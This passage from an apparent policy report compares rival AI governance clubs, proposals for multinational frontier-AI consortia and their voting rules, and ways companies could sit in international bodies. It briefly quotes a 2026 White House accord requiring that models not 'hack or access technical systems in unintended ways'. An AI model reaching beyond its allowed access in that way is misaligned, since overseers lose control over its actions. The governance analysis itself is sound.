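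Washington's known response was a threat. In the draft letter, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and told partners to "choose deliberately". According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, one source told Reuters it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative for a competing one. But American officials had welcomed Kazakhstan partly for its minerals, and expelling it would put those at risk. In this case, the club's leader turned to a penalty before a better offer. The case is not evidence on whether rival clubs would relax safety conditions to attract members, because Pax Silica had no known safety conditions.

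The Gulf states provide better evidence, though it is mixed. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and received a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, in a deal the Biden administration had encouraged. The United States used its better technology to obtain stricter terms, but those terms protected American technology from China and did little to establish whether G42's models were safe.

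In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's planned limits on chip exports and announced a huge data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, argued that strict limits would drive buyers to Huawei. This is close to the theory's prediction that a supplier will relax its conditions for fear of a rival. But the administration also wanted the sales and the Gulf's investment, and might have done the same without Huawei. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East later reported a further relaxation for the Emirates, following their support in the conflict with Iran. If the relaxation was a reward for military help, it had little to do with Chinese competition or safety.

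India belongs to Pax Silica and has also supported the BRICS position that the United Nations should lead on AI. This helps India keep access to American technology without committing to every American rule. But its bargaining position is weaker than it looks, because India has a border dispute with China and the United States has little reason to fear that it will rely on Chinese AI.

Smaller states can hedge more easily. Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have all joined both WAICO and the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima process. Neither body requires much of them, so they lose almost nothing by belonging to both.

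These cases support the prediction about benefits better than the one about safety, because both leaders have offered more technology but neither had strict safety conditions to begin with. Competition may therefore harm safety by discouraging new conditions, because the first club to demand audits of frontier training would give its members a reason to prefer the other.

### How China and the West see WAICO

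Chinese leaders justify the organisation mainly by the danger that countries will be shut out of AI. In 2025 Li warned that without global coordination, AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies and leave the Global South behind. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He wanted AI kept under human control, but he objected to stretching the idea of national security and to putting one country's security above that of others, and Beijing sees American chip controls as examples of both.

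Chinese universities are developing the same case. Fudan University in Shanghai has published an index that rates AI governance from the perspective of the Global South. The university's vice president, Chen Zhimin, said its reports present the positions of "China and the Global South", according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. This groups China with countries whose interests differ from its own. A country with no frontier developer, for example, may want inspections of Chinese laboratories as much as of American ones.

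*Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025) gives the fullest argument for China's plan. Dzodin, a fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argued in the state-owned China Daily that American packages of chips, models and standards would force countries to choose sides and undermine universal safety guardrails. The draft letter a year later bore out his prediction about choosing sides. His concern about guardrails also applies to WAICO, which has yet to produce any. Dzodin also compares the Chinese proposal to CERN, but CERN's members pay for a shared laboratory, and nothing announced for WAICO comes close to that.

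UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the project some legitimacy by attending the conference. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His objection applies to Pax Silica and to most of the concerts and clubs that Western authors propose. WAICO formally avoids it because anyone may join, but one member has nearly all of the group's compute.

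*Waico*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Singapore's The Business Times, argues that Western observers underestimate WAICO when they dismiss it as a show, as they tend to do. It notes that no G7 or EU country has joined, but argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. For instance, if Togo's officials learn on Chinese models and its hospitals adopt a Chinese data standard, Chinese suppliers will have an advantage whenever Togo buys a new system. American exporters seek the same advantage, and China's commercial interest doesn't make the training less useful to Togo.

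### Whether two clubs could negotiate with each other

A more hopeful view is that rival clubs could make an agreement easier. Each leader would discipline its own members, and the two leaders would then negotiate with each other, which is simpler than negotiating among more than 60 governments. Something similar happened with nuclear technology after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers met in London and agreed on common conditions for exports, so that a buyer could no longer get looser terms by switching suppliers. The two superpowers were rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear states. The arrangement did not bind suppliers outside it, such as China, which helped Pakistan.

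Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, outlines a treaty that rivals might agree on. It would cover only the prevention of a global catastrophe, leaving out human rights and every other value the parties do not share. The treaty would set basic safety requirements, create a system for reporting and overseeing the development of very capable AI, and establish a procedure for crises. Bayer argues that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a bottleneck. Since she doubts that restrictions on chips or models would hold, she would create a new one by registering the software interfaces that connect powerful models to networks. A developer that broke the rules could lose its access keys. This would not stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

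For two clubs to work in this way, each leader would need something valuable to take away from a disobedient member. The United States has its cloud services and closed models, but China has much less as long as its developers publish their best work. Both leaders would also have to enforce the same minimum rules, or a member that disliked one club's rules could move to the other. And like the nuclear suppliers after 1974, both would have to care more about keeping dangerous systems out of a third country than about winning it as a customer. The competition over Kazakhstan and the Gulf suggests that they do not yet have that priority.

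Even then, the clubs would discipline the wrong states. The developers most likely to build a dangerous system are in the United States and China, and neither Kazakhstan nor Japan can make its club's leader slow down. Both leading countries would have to accept the limits themselves, perhaps through the dialogue they began in September 2026. The clubs could then stop developers from escaping those limits by moving abroad. As a modest start, both governments could refuse to supply large AI clusters to any country that does not report serious AI accidents, and report their own.

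## Consortia that would build frontier AI jointly

A state can belong to Pax Silica, WAICO or both and still own no part of the AI models it uses. A consortium would make each member state a part-owner of a frontier developer. The proposals differ on whether it should replace private developers or compete with them.

### Four designs

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), whose laboratory would be the only one allowed to carry out training runs above 10²⁴ operations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The limit is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so no company could train even a model of that generation. Cloud providers would enforce the ban by refusing training jobs above the limit.

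MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that their behaviour has provable limits. They would train more capable models only if they succeeded, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet that such redesigns work. The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Its staff would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaks. Members would first share scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, and later the profits from general systems if these proved controllable. The plan has no funding formula or voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a model is safe enough to release. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that MAGIC, as the only lawful producer, should also stop illegal development elsewhere.

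Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an allied public-private partnership that would gradually absorb private developers. As a pilot, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU states would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train a model with the leading companies. Governments, technology companies and large investors would share the cost. If the pilot succeeded, the partners would build a bigger cluster every year or two, and chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership.

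Belfield considers giving every state a vote, weighting votes by contributions, and requiring consensus. He expects the US government to reject all three, because it could be outvoted or the project could stall. It would therefore make the decisions itself after consulting allies, who could object or leave. American security agencies would guard the cluster on American soil. Members would use the finished model over the internet or run copies at licensed and monitored companies, much as power stations receive enriched uranium from a central plant. He cites the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution determined its access, as one precedent. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

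Several plans share the label "CERN for AI". Belfield mentions a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, with CERN as the explicit inspiration. At CERN, states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and the founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. The publication rule suits particle physics, but it might require a frontier AI laboratory to publish a model that helps people make a pathogen. Belfield instead values CERN because its members built a series of ever larger accelerators and decided on each one separately, so they never had to commit all the money at the start.

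Abecassis and colleagues also cite CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus in their blueprint for mid-sized economies. Members would contribute money, chips, data or researchers and could receive access in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would run a few core sites and take most decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The founders would choose later whether to license the models, offer them through a central provider, or publish them. Leaving that choice open makes the blueprint easier for governments to support, but nobody can judge how well it would contain a dangerous model until the founders decide.

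| | MAGIC | Belfield's partnership | A laboratory on CERN's model | The blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that accepts the ban | United States, close allies and companies | Mostly European states | Mid-sized economies |
| Funding | Member states, no formula | Governments, companies and investors | States, by national income | Money, chips, data or staff |
| The model | Stays in the laboratory until vetted | Online access or licensed copies | Published | Founders decide later |
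| Security | Isolated site, monitored staff | US security agencies | Little, if results are public | Members' own data centres where possible |
| Decisions | No rule | Washington, after consultation | One vote per state | Managers overseen by members |

### Whether mid-sized economies can afford it

Abecassis and colleagues claim that mid-sized economies could reach the frontier by pooling their resources. They counted the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. They expected Europe to build five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips, which together would be several times what those six countries had. But by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures from 2026, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the five sites would add only about 2.5%.

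The blueprint also projects how much the leading training run and the leading cluster will cost.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A dozen rich states could afford these sums, but each figure covers only one run or one cluster, and a leading company may take on several such projects a year. The figures for runs also exclude salaries, and the blueprint repeats Epoch AI's warning that the underlying method has significant limitations. Dario Amodei expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, which is four to nine times the blueprint's figure for that year.

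One European purchase suggests that the estimate for clusters is about right. In February 2026 the French developer Mistral borrowed $830 million against 13,800 Nvidia chips in a new data centre near Paris, according to the newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*. If the loan covered most of the cost, a gigafactory with 100,000 such chips would cost about $6 billion, and five about $30 billion. The blueprint counted just over €20 billion in EU commitments, so private investors would have to supply some of the rest.

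The leading American companies spend far more. According to the blueprint, American companies were expected to put more than $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025. Even if they spent only that much again in 2026, it would pay for about 50 gigafactories at Mistral's price. Abecassis and colleagues would concentrate on better algorithms and more reliable models instead of matching this spending. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with less money. This approach may produce a good model, but richer companies can often adopt a better algorithm too and run it on many more chips.

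On talent, the blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone who grew up in India or France and now works in California, so it shows how many researchers have ties to other countries but not how many would move. Citations also favour established academics over the engineers who can keep a huge training run going.

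The partnership would still have to buy American-designed chips, so the US government could limit its growth. Some states may also prefer to download a free model. The blueprint puts open models more than six months behind the frontier in its comparison of strategies, but later puts some only three months behind. If the shorter lag is right, a state could get much of what it wants without paying for a consortium. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments will probably stop developers from publishing models once these become dangerous enough, and that free models would then fall behind.

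### Intelsat's weighted votes

Intelsat is the most useful precedent for a consortium that the United States leads but does not wholly control. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a global satellite system. Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill recommend it as a model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

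Companies could sign Intelsat's commercial agreement. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lets each government sign the commercial agreement itself or name a public or private body to sign. The American signatory was COMSAT, a company set up under a 1962 act of Congress. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half. COMSAT also managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

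Each Intelsat signatory owned a share of the satellite system in proportion to its payments towards the estimated $200 million cost, and its votes equalled its share. The first shares were based on forecasts of telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members reduced everyone's share, but a limit on the new members' combined share kept the American share above half.

The committee tried to reach unanimous decisions and usually did. Otherwise, a simple majority was enough for most matters, so the United States could decide alone. But for 14 kinds of decision, the United States needed the agreement of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European votes. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite, the requirement fell to 8.5%.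 Europe could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days, but could not block them if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States.

The United States promised to renegotiate in return for these terms. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40% and began to transfer management from COMSAT to Intelsat. By then the system had reached every inhabited continent, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and the satellite operator SES bought it in July 2025. The intergovernmental body that remains, ITSO, has 149 member states and oversees the company's duty to provide a public service (ITSO, 2025).

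Forethought concludes that a few allies could set up an AI project quickly if they agreed on temporary terms first and gave the United States most of the votes. Allies might get better terms than they did in 1964, because the United States could build satellites without their help but needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips for AI. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that AI's greater military importance would make Washington less willing to share.

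Intelsat's members also had free access to its inventions and technical data. If members of an AI consortium had the same right, any of them could become a source of leaks or start its own project. Mistakes were also easier to correct in 1964, since a poorly chosen satellite could be replaced.

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed an Intelsat for AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which he describes as work in progress. The United States would own 52% and eight other founders would own 15% between them. Outside investors could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to countries that stopped training frontier models. Ordinary decisions would require a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, including the release of a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

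The founders' consent may be the more important safeguard. If only the founders had voting shares at first, and unsold shares did not count, the United States would have 78% of the votes, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Yet MacAskill's draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' consent.

### A vote on releasing a dangerous model

Suppose six states own a consortium. The United States has 50% of the votes, Germany 14%, Japan 12%, Britain 10%, South Korea 8% and Canada 6%. Their new model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and exploit them without human help. The American government wants to let companies in all six countries use the model, because it would also help those companies find flaws in their own systems. Japan and South Korea agree. Germany, Britain and Canada want to wait until hospitals have repaired their software.

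The table shows what happens under four voting rules, first with South Korea in favour and then if it changes its mind.

| Rule | Needed for release | South Korea in favour (70%) | South Korea against (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than 50% | Released | Released |
| Intelsat's rule | American votes plus 12.5% | Released | Delayed for 60 days, then released if the 8.5% rule applies |
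| Two-thirds of votes | 66.7% | Released | Blocked |
| Two-thirds of votes and of members | 66.7% and four states | Blocked | Blocked |

A simple majority rule barely restrains the United States, which needs only one ally, however small. Under the strictest rule, Germany, Britain and Canada can together block a release with only 30% of the votes. The United States can veto a release under any of the rules, because nothing can pass without its 50%.

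Suppose the consortium releases the model and criminals use it to attack hospitals. Japan joins Germany, Britain and Canada in asking to withdraw it. They have 42% of the votes, too few under any of the four rules, so the United States alone can keep the model in use. A rule that makes release difficult can therefore make withdrawal difficult too. It would be safer to require a large majority for release and let a minority, perhaps a third of the votes, suspend a model. Even then, suspension would work only if the consortium still controlled every copy.

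The American government might also ignore the vote and seize the data centres. To guard against this, MacAskill would put half of them outside the United States and give the leaders of each founding member a switch to shut down the project's data centres. If engineers can make it work, he would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require two-thirds of them. These measures would give small members real power. But one government could misuse its switch in a trade dispute, and a divided model is less secure while it is running, because the chips then need it in usable form.

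### Racing, abuse and secrets

MAGIC would end the race to build frontier AI if every state with enough chips obeyed the ban. If China stayed out, members would have stopped their own companies while a rival continued. The blueprint would not require anyone to stop, so its laboratory would be another competitor in the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible laboratory would attract the best researchers and push other developers to raise their standards. But governments that had spent billions to reach the frontier would be tempted to shorten safety tests if they fell behind.

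Belfield and MacAskill would merge Western developers and use the resulting lead to proceed more carefully. MacAskill would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Speeding up makes sense only if the project slows down later. China might also respond by spending more. Intelsat kept its near-monopoly partly because the Soviet Union was behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international system, whereas China has much stronger reasons to compete in AI.

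Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less than an American one, because Washington could hardly plan a surprise attack with AI without its partners noticing. The partners could also show China edited results of their safety tests. This is plausible if allied officials work inside the project and see what it is training, but less so if Washington makes all the decisions and chooses what to tell its allies.

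MacAskill's strongest reason for sharing control is that one leader could use superintelligence to establish a dictatorship. Other governments would insist on checks because they would fear for their own independence. But their officials would need to know a good deal about the models to use those checks, and each official could leak or sell secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets of the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. As Belfield notes, Americans spied on the project too, and after the war the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb they had helped to build. Allies therefore have good reason to get their rights in writing before they contribute researchers.

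Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. That would protect secrets, but a government whose scientists cannot see the research would have to trust the laboratory's claim that a model is safe.

A consortium might still protect its models better than companies do. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels, and a developer at the third can probably stop criminal gangs. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no leading company had reached that level. Protection against hostile states would require background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. These conditions would put off many researchers, a particular problem for the blueprint because it relies on attracting them from companies.

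### What governments have committed

No government is known to have promised to move its country's frontier training into a consortium, or to let other states vote on releasing a model. The main commitments so far are European, and most concern computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission promised to raise €200 billion for AI from public and private sources, including €20 billion for gigafactories, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. The gigafactories would give researchers and companies computing power to train their own models.

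In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. *Sovereign Compute* reports that EUROPA may use up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year. CERN has agreed to build a large physics model with Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

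The closest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The states plan to pool computing time in a public consortium open to other states. The consortium would own a non-profit laboratory that hires researchers and chooses projects. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. That is €160 million a year, less than a fifth of what the blueprint expected a single leading training run to cost in 2026.

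The seven governments are also considering providing 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these were H100s running at 30–40% of peak speed, as is typical of large training runs, a single project using them all for a year could train a model with roughly five to seven times GPT-4's compute. But EFAI plans to divide the time among projects on simulation, models of the physical world and new learning methods.

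At the same Paris meeting, eight European companies promised joint projects on chips, data centres and industrial AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports that six national leaders signed the pledge. Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models, but the pledge does not create a jointly governed developer. EFAI would have one, though its founders have not decided whether, or on what terms, it would publish its models.

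## Whether AI companies could be members

The seven states behind EFAI would control their laboratory, but a government that joined a concert or a club would usually have to make private companies keep its promises. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) conclude that companies should attend the summits and sign the agreements. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was running another developer, Inflection AI, when the essay came out, so he might have attended the summits himself under this proposal.

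### Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what frontier models can do, who may use them and where. These companies guard their algorithms so closely that governments do not fully understand what they are supposed to regulate, and the models change faster than legislators can act. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore consider any set of rules that leaves the companies out "doomed to fail". They add that the rules must reach every developer in every country, because a single runaway model could do enormous damage.

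Bremmer and Suleyman would give companies less power than states. Companies would help write the rules and commit to them by signing, but could not block them. Governments would settle some matters alone, keep a final veto over policy, and guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

They propose three institutions. A global scientific panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is. A regime modelled on Cold War arms control would monitor chips and data centres, to slow the race between the United States and China and keep dangerous systems from spreading. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to emergencies, much as the Financial Stability Board does in finance, and could remove a dangerous open-weight model from the internet or direct national authorities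 to do so. Eurasia Group's one-page summary, *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), lists the largest American and Chinese technology companies among the founders of the arms-control regime.

None of the institutions that the proposals copy has companies as members. Only governments belong to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Financial Stability Board consists of finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies, and the banks whose risks it monitors are not members. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors monitored the gate of a factory in Utah run by Hercules, a private company that was not a party to the treaty. Governments can evidently regulate a powerful industry without making it a party, provided they know enough about it. The US government knew what Hercules built because it was the customer, but it knows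 much less about a model that a company trains for its own use.

### Four kinds of seat

The Carnegie Endowment expects some AI bodies to admit only states and others to give companies formal membership alongside governments. A company could take part as an invited expert, an observer, a non-voting member, or a voting party.

In Haass and Kupchan's proposed concert, Google would be an invited expert. The members would hear from it and then decide among themselves. The UN Security Council already treats outside speakers this way. Its president proposes them, and they may take part if no member objects, as in the September 2025 debate on AI (United Nations, 2025).

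Observers attend regularly, without an invitation to each discussion. The UN climate convention admits any qualified organisation as an observer unless a third of the governments present object. Observers must be non-profit, so companies send their staff through trade associations. Observers can watch open sessions, speak when the chair allows it, and lobby delegates in the corridors, but governments can close a meeting to them.

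The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, admits companies as "sector members" alongside its 194 member states. A company normally needs its government's approval to join, and a large one pays about 32,000 Swiss francs a year. Company engineers write much of the technical text. Companies and governments both comment on drafts of purely technical standards, which can pass unless at least two of the states present oppose them. Only states can approve standards with consequences for regulation or sign the treaties on radio frequencies. The standards are voluntary until a government writes them into law.

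The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives business a vote. Each country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. The government chooses the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's main employers' and workers' organisations, and all four may vote as they like. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every employer delegate opposed a convention and everyone else supported it, it would pass with 75%. To block it, employers would need more than a sixth of the governments to vote against it too. In 1996 most employers' delegates declined to support a convention on people who work from home. Governments and workers adopted it anyway, but only about a dozen countries have ratified it.

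| Seat | What binds the company | Who answers for a breach | If its home government disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited expert | Nothing | Nobody | The company can say so, and the government decides |
| Observer | Rules of conduct at meetings | The observer, which can lose its pass | The company can lobby other governments |
| Member without a vote (ITU) | Fees and procedures, plus any standard its own country makes law | The company, under national law | The government can refuse to approve its membership |
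| Voting party (ILO) | National law, once its country ratifies | The state, before the ILO | The delegate can vote against the government, which can decline to ratify |

Employers have a vote in the ILO, but a convention places no duty on them until a state makes it law. Bremmer and Suleyman want AI companies to sign agreements themselves, which would bind developers directly. Intelsat is the closest precedent, but the companies that signed its commercial agreement did so in place of their governments.

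A company that signs for itself still has to obey the law at home, so its promises are most reliable where its government agrees or has no opinion. Suppose Anthropic promised a club that the members' testing institutes would have a month with each new model before its release. If the US government disliked the arrangement and restricted foreign access to the model, as it did in June 2026, Anthropic would have to break its promise, and the club could do little except complain to Washington.

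### What companies have promised so far

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They came from a wider range of countries than most clubs of states have managed to include. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

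About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework when the Paris summit opened, and xAI's was only a draft. The companies had also promised to be open about the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. Google denied it, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. A California law of September 2025 has since given part of the Seoul promise legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but does not require them to hold back a model they consider too dangerous.

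Developers also have their own club, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum writes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to warn one another of threats, worrying capabilities, and weaknesses in their models. This agreement resembles the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026, except that the companies know more than the two governments about the systems involved. But no government belongs to the forum, and all six companies are American.

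The clearest case of companies disagreeing with their home government came at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the council as invited speakers. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models and a system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). He also suggested starting with "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI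 (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

The two positions are closer than they sound, since governments could adopt common tests without creating a regulator. Still, the council heard something from the companies that it would not have heard from their government, even though the companies held the weakest of the four seats. The companies gave up nothing in exchange. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, but no council member can hold him to that.

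### The White House accord

Six days later, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI train frontier models, and the sixth company, Nvidia, makes the chips.

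The text fits on a page and has four layers. A company must monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It must also make sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards.

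Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Breaking the accord carries no penalty, though a company that advertised an audit and never held one might face a claim that it had misled its customers.

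The administration has at least set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that it met the companies on 3 December, and that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditors are any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells such assessments. California passed laws in October to set up a process for validating AI auditors, which might provide an answer.

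Trump also told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the accord's text does not provide for that. Google has no right to inspect OpenAI, and each company's audit reports go to its own board. Foreign governments have no part in the accord, so a British minister who wanted to know whether a model was safe would still depend on the British testing institute and the developer's goodwill. The accord does even less for other states than the G7's Hiroshima code, which at least leads to published reports.

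### Capture, double representation and the public

Companies can influence rules without being members. A draft American executive order on AI would have given officials 90 days with advanced models before release. Trump delayed signing it in May 2026 after industry objected, according to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The version he signed in June, the subject of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), asks for about a month. A month may be long enough, and the timing does not prove that the objections caused the change. In August the leading developers went to the White House to discuss the government's unpublished rules for frontier models, which made smaller laboratories unhappy, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

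A formal seat could make such influence easier to see if the body published who proposed what, but it could also entrench that influence. Member companies would know the rules early and could favour requirements that they already met and that a small competitor could not afford. Bremmer and Suleyman's veto for governments would help only if officials understood the proposals well enough to know when to use it.

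Company seats would also increase the weight of the United States, where all six signatories of the accord are based. If seats went to the most capable developers, the United States would have its own delegation, alongside several from companies that have their staff and data centres there and are subject to its courts.

The ILO avoids this by giving each country one employers' delegate, however large its economy. Suppose each of Haass and Kupchan's six members sent two government delegates, one from a developer and one to speak for the public. A cap on training would need two-thirds of the votes, or 16 of 24. If only the six developers opposed it, it would pass with 18. It would still pass, with exactly 16, if the American government joined them, but it would fail with 14 if the Chinese government did too. Without the developers, the cap would need 12 of 18 votes and would pass with 14 even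 if both governments opposed it.

A cap that Washington and Beijing both rejected would restrain almost no one, so the developers' votes matter less than the arithmetic implies. Equal seats also defeat the original purpose, which was to give OpenAI a seat because of what it knows and controls. Under this rule, OpenAI would share one vote with Anthropic and Google, while a developer in Russia would have its own vote.

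Some developers would not be independent of their governments. Bremmer and Suleyman observe that China has integrated its technology companies into the state, so a Chinese company would probably vote with its government, while an American one might well defy its own. The ILO had this problem with the Soviet Union, which rejoined in 1954 and sent managers of state enterprises as its employers' delegates. Western employers protested for years that these delegates effectively gave the Soviet government a third vote. In 1975 Henry Kissinger gave notice that the United States would leave the ILO, and the first complaint in his letter was the erosion of independent representation. The United States left in 1977 and returned in 1980.

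The companies also have no mandate from the public, as some of their leaders admit. Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies draw no legitimacy from democracy or a social contract. At the ILO, an employers' delegate speaks for an organisation with many member firms, and a workers' delegate has an equal vote. An AI body has no obvious equivalent of the trade unions. Bremmer and Suleyman would invite scientists, ethicists, unions and civil society groups, but they do not say who would choose them or how much influence they would have.

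The opposing worry is that rules written without developers will be ill-informed or ineffective. The order of June 2026 is good evidence for the first concern. If officials had asked Anthropic before issuing it, they could have learned in an afternoon that it would cut off Americans too. But consulting the company would have been enough. An invited expert can supply such facts, and a non-voting member can correct a draft before it becomes a rule.

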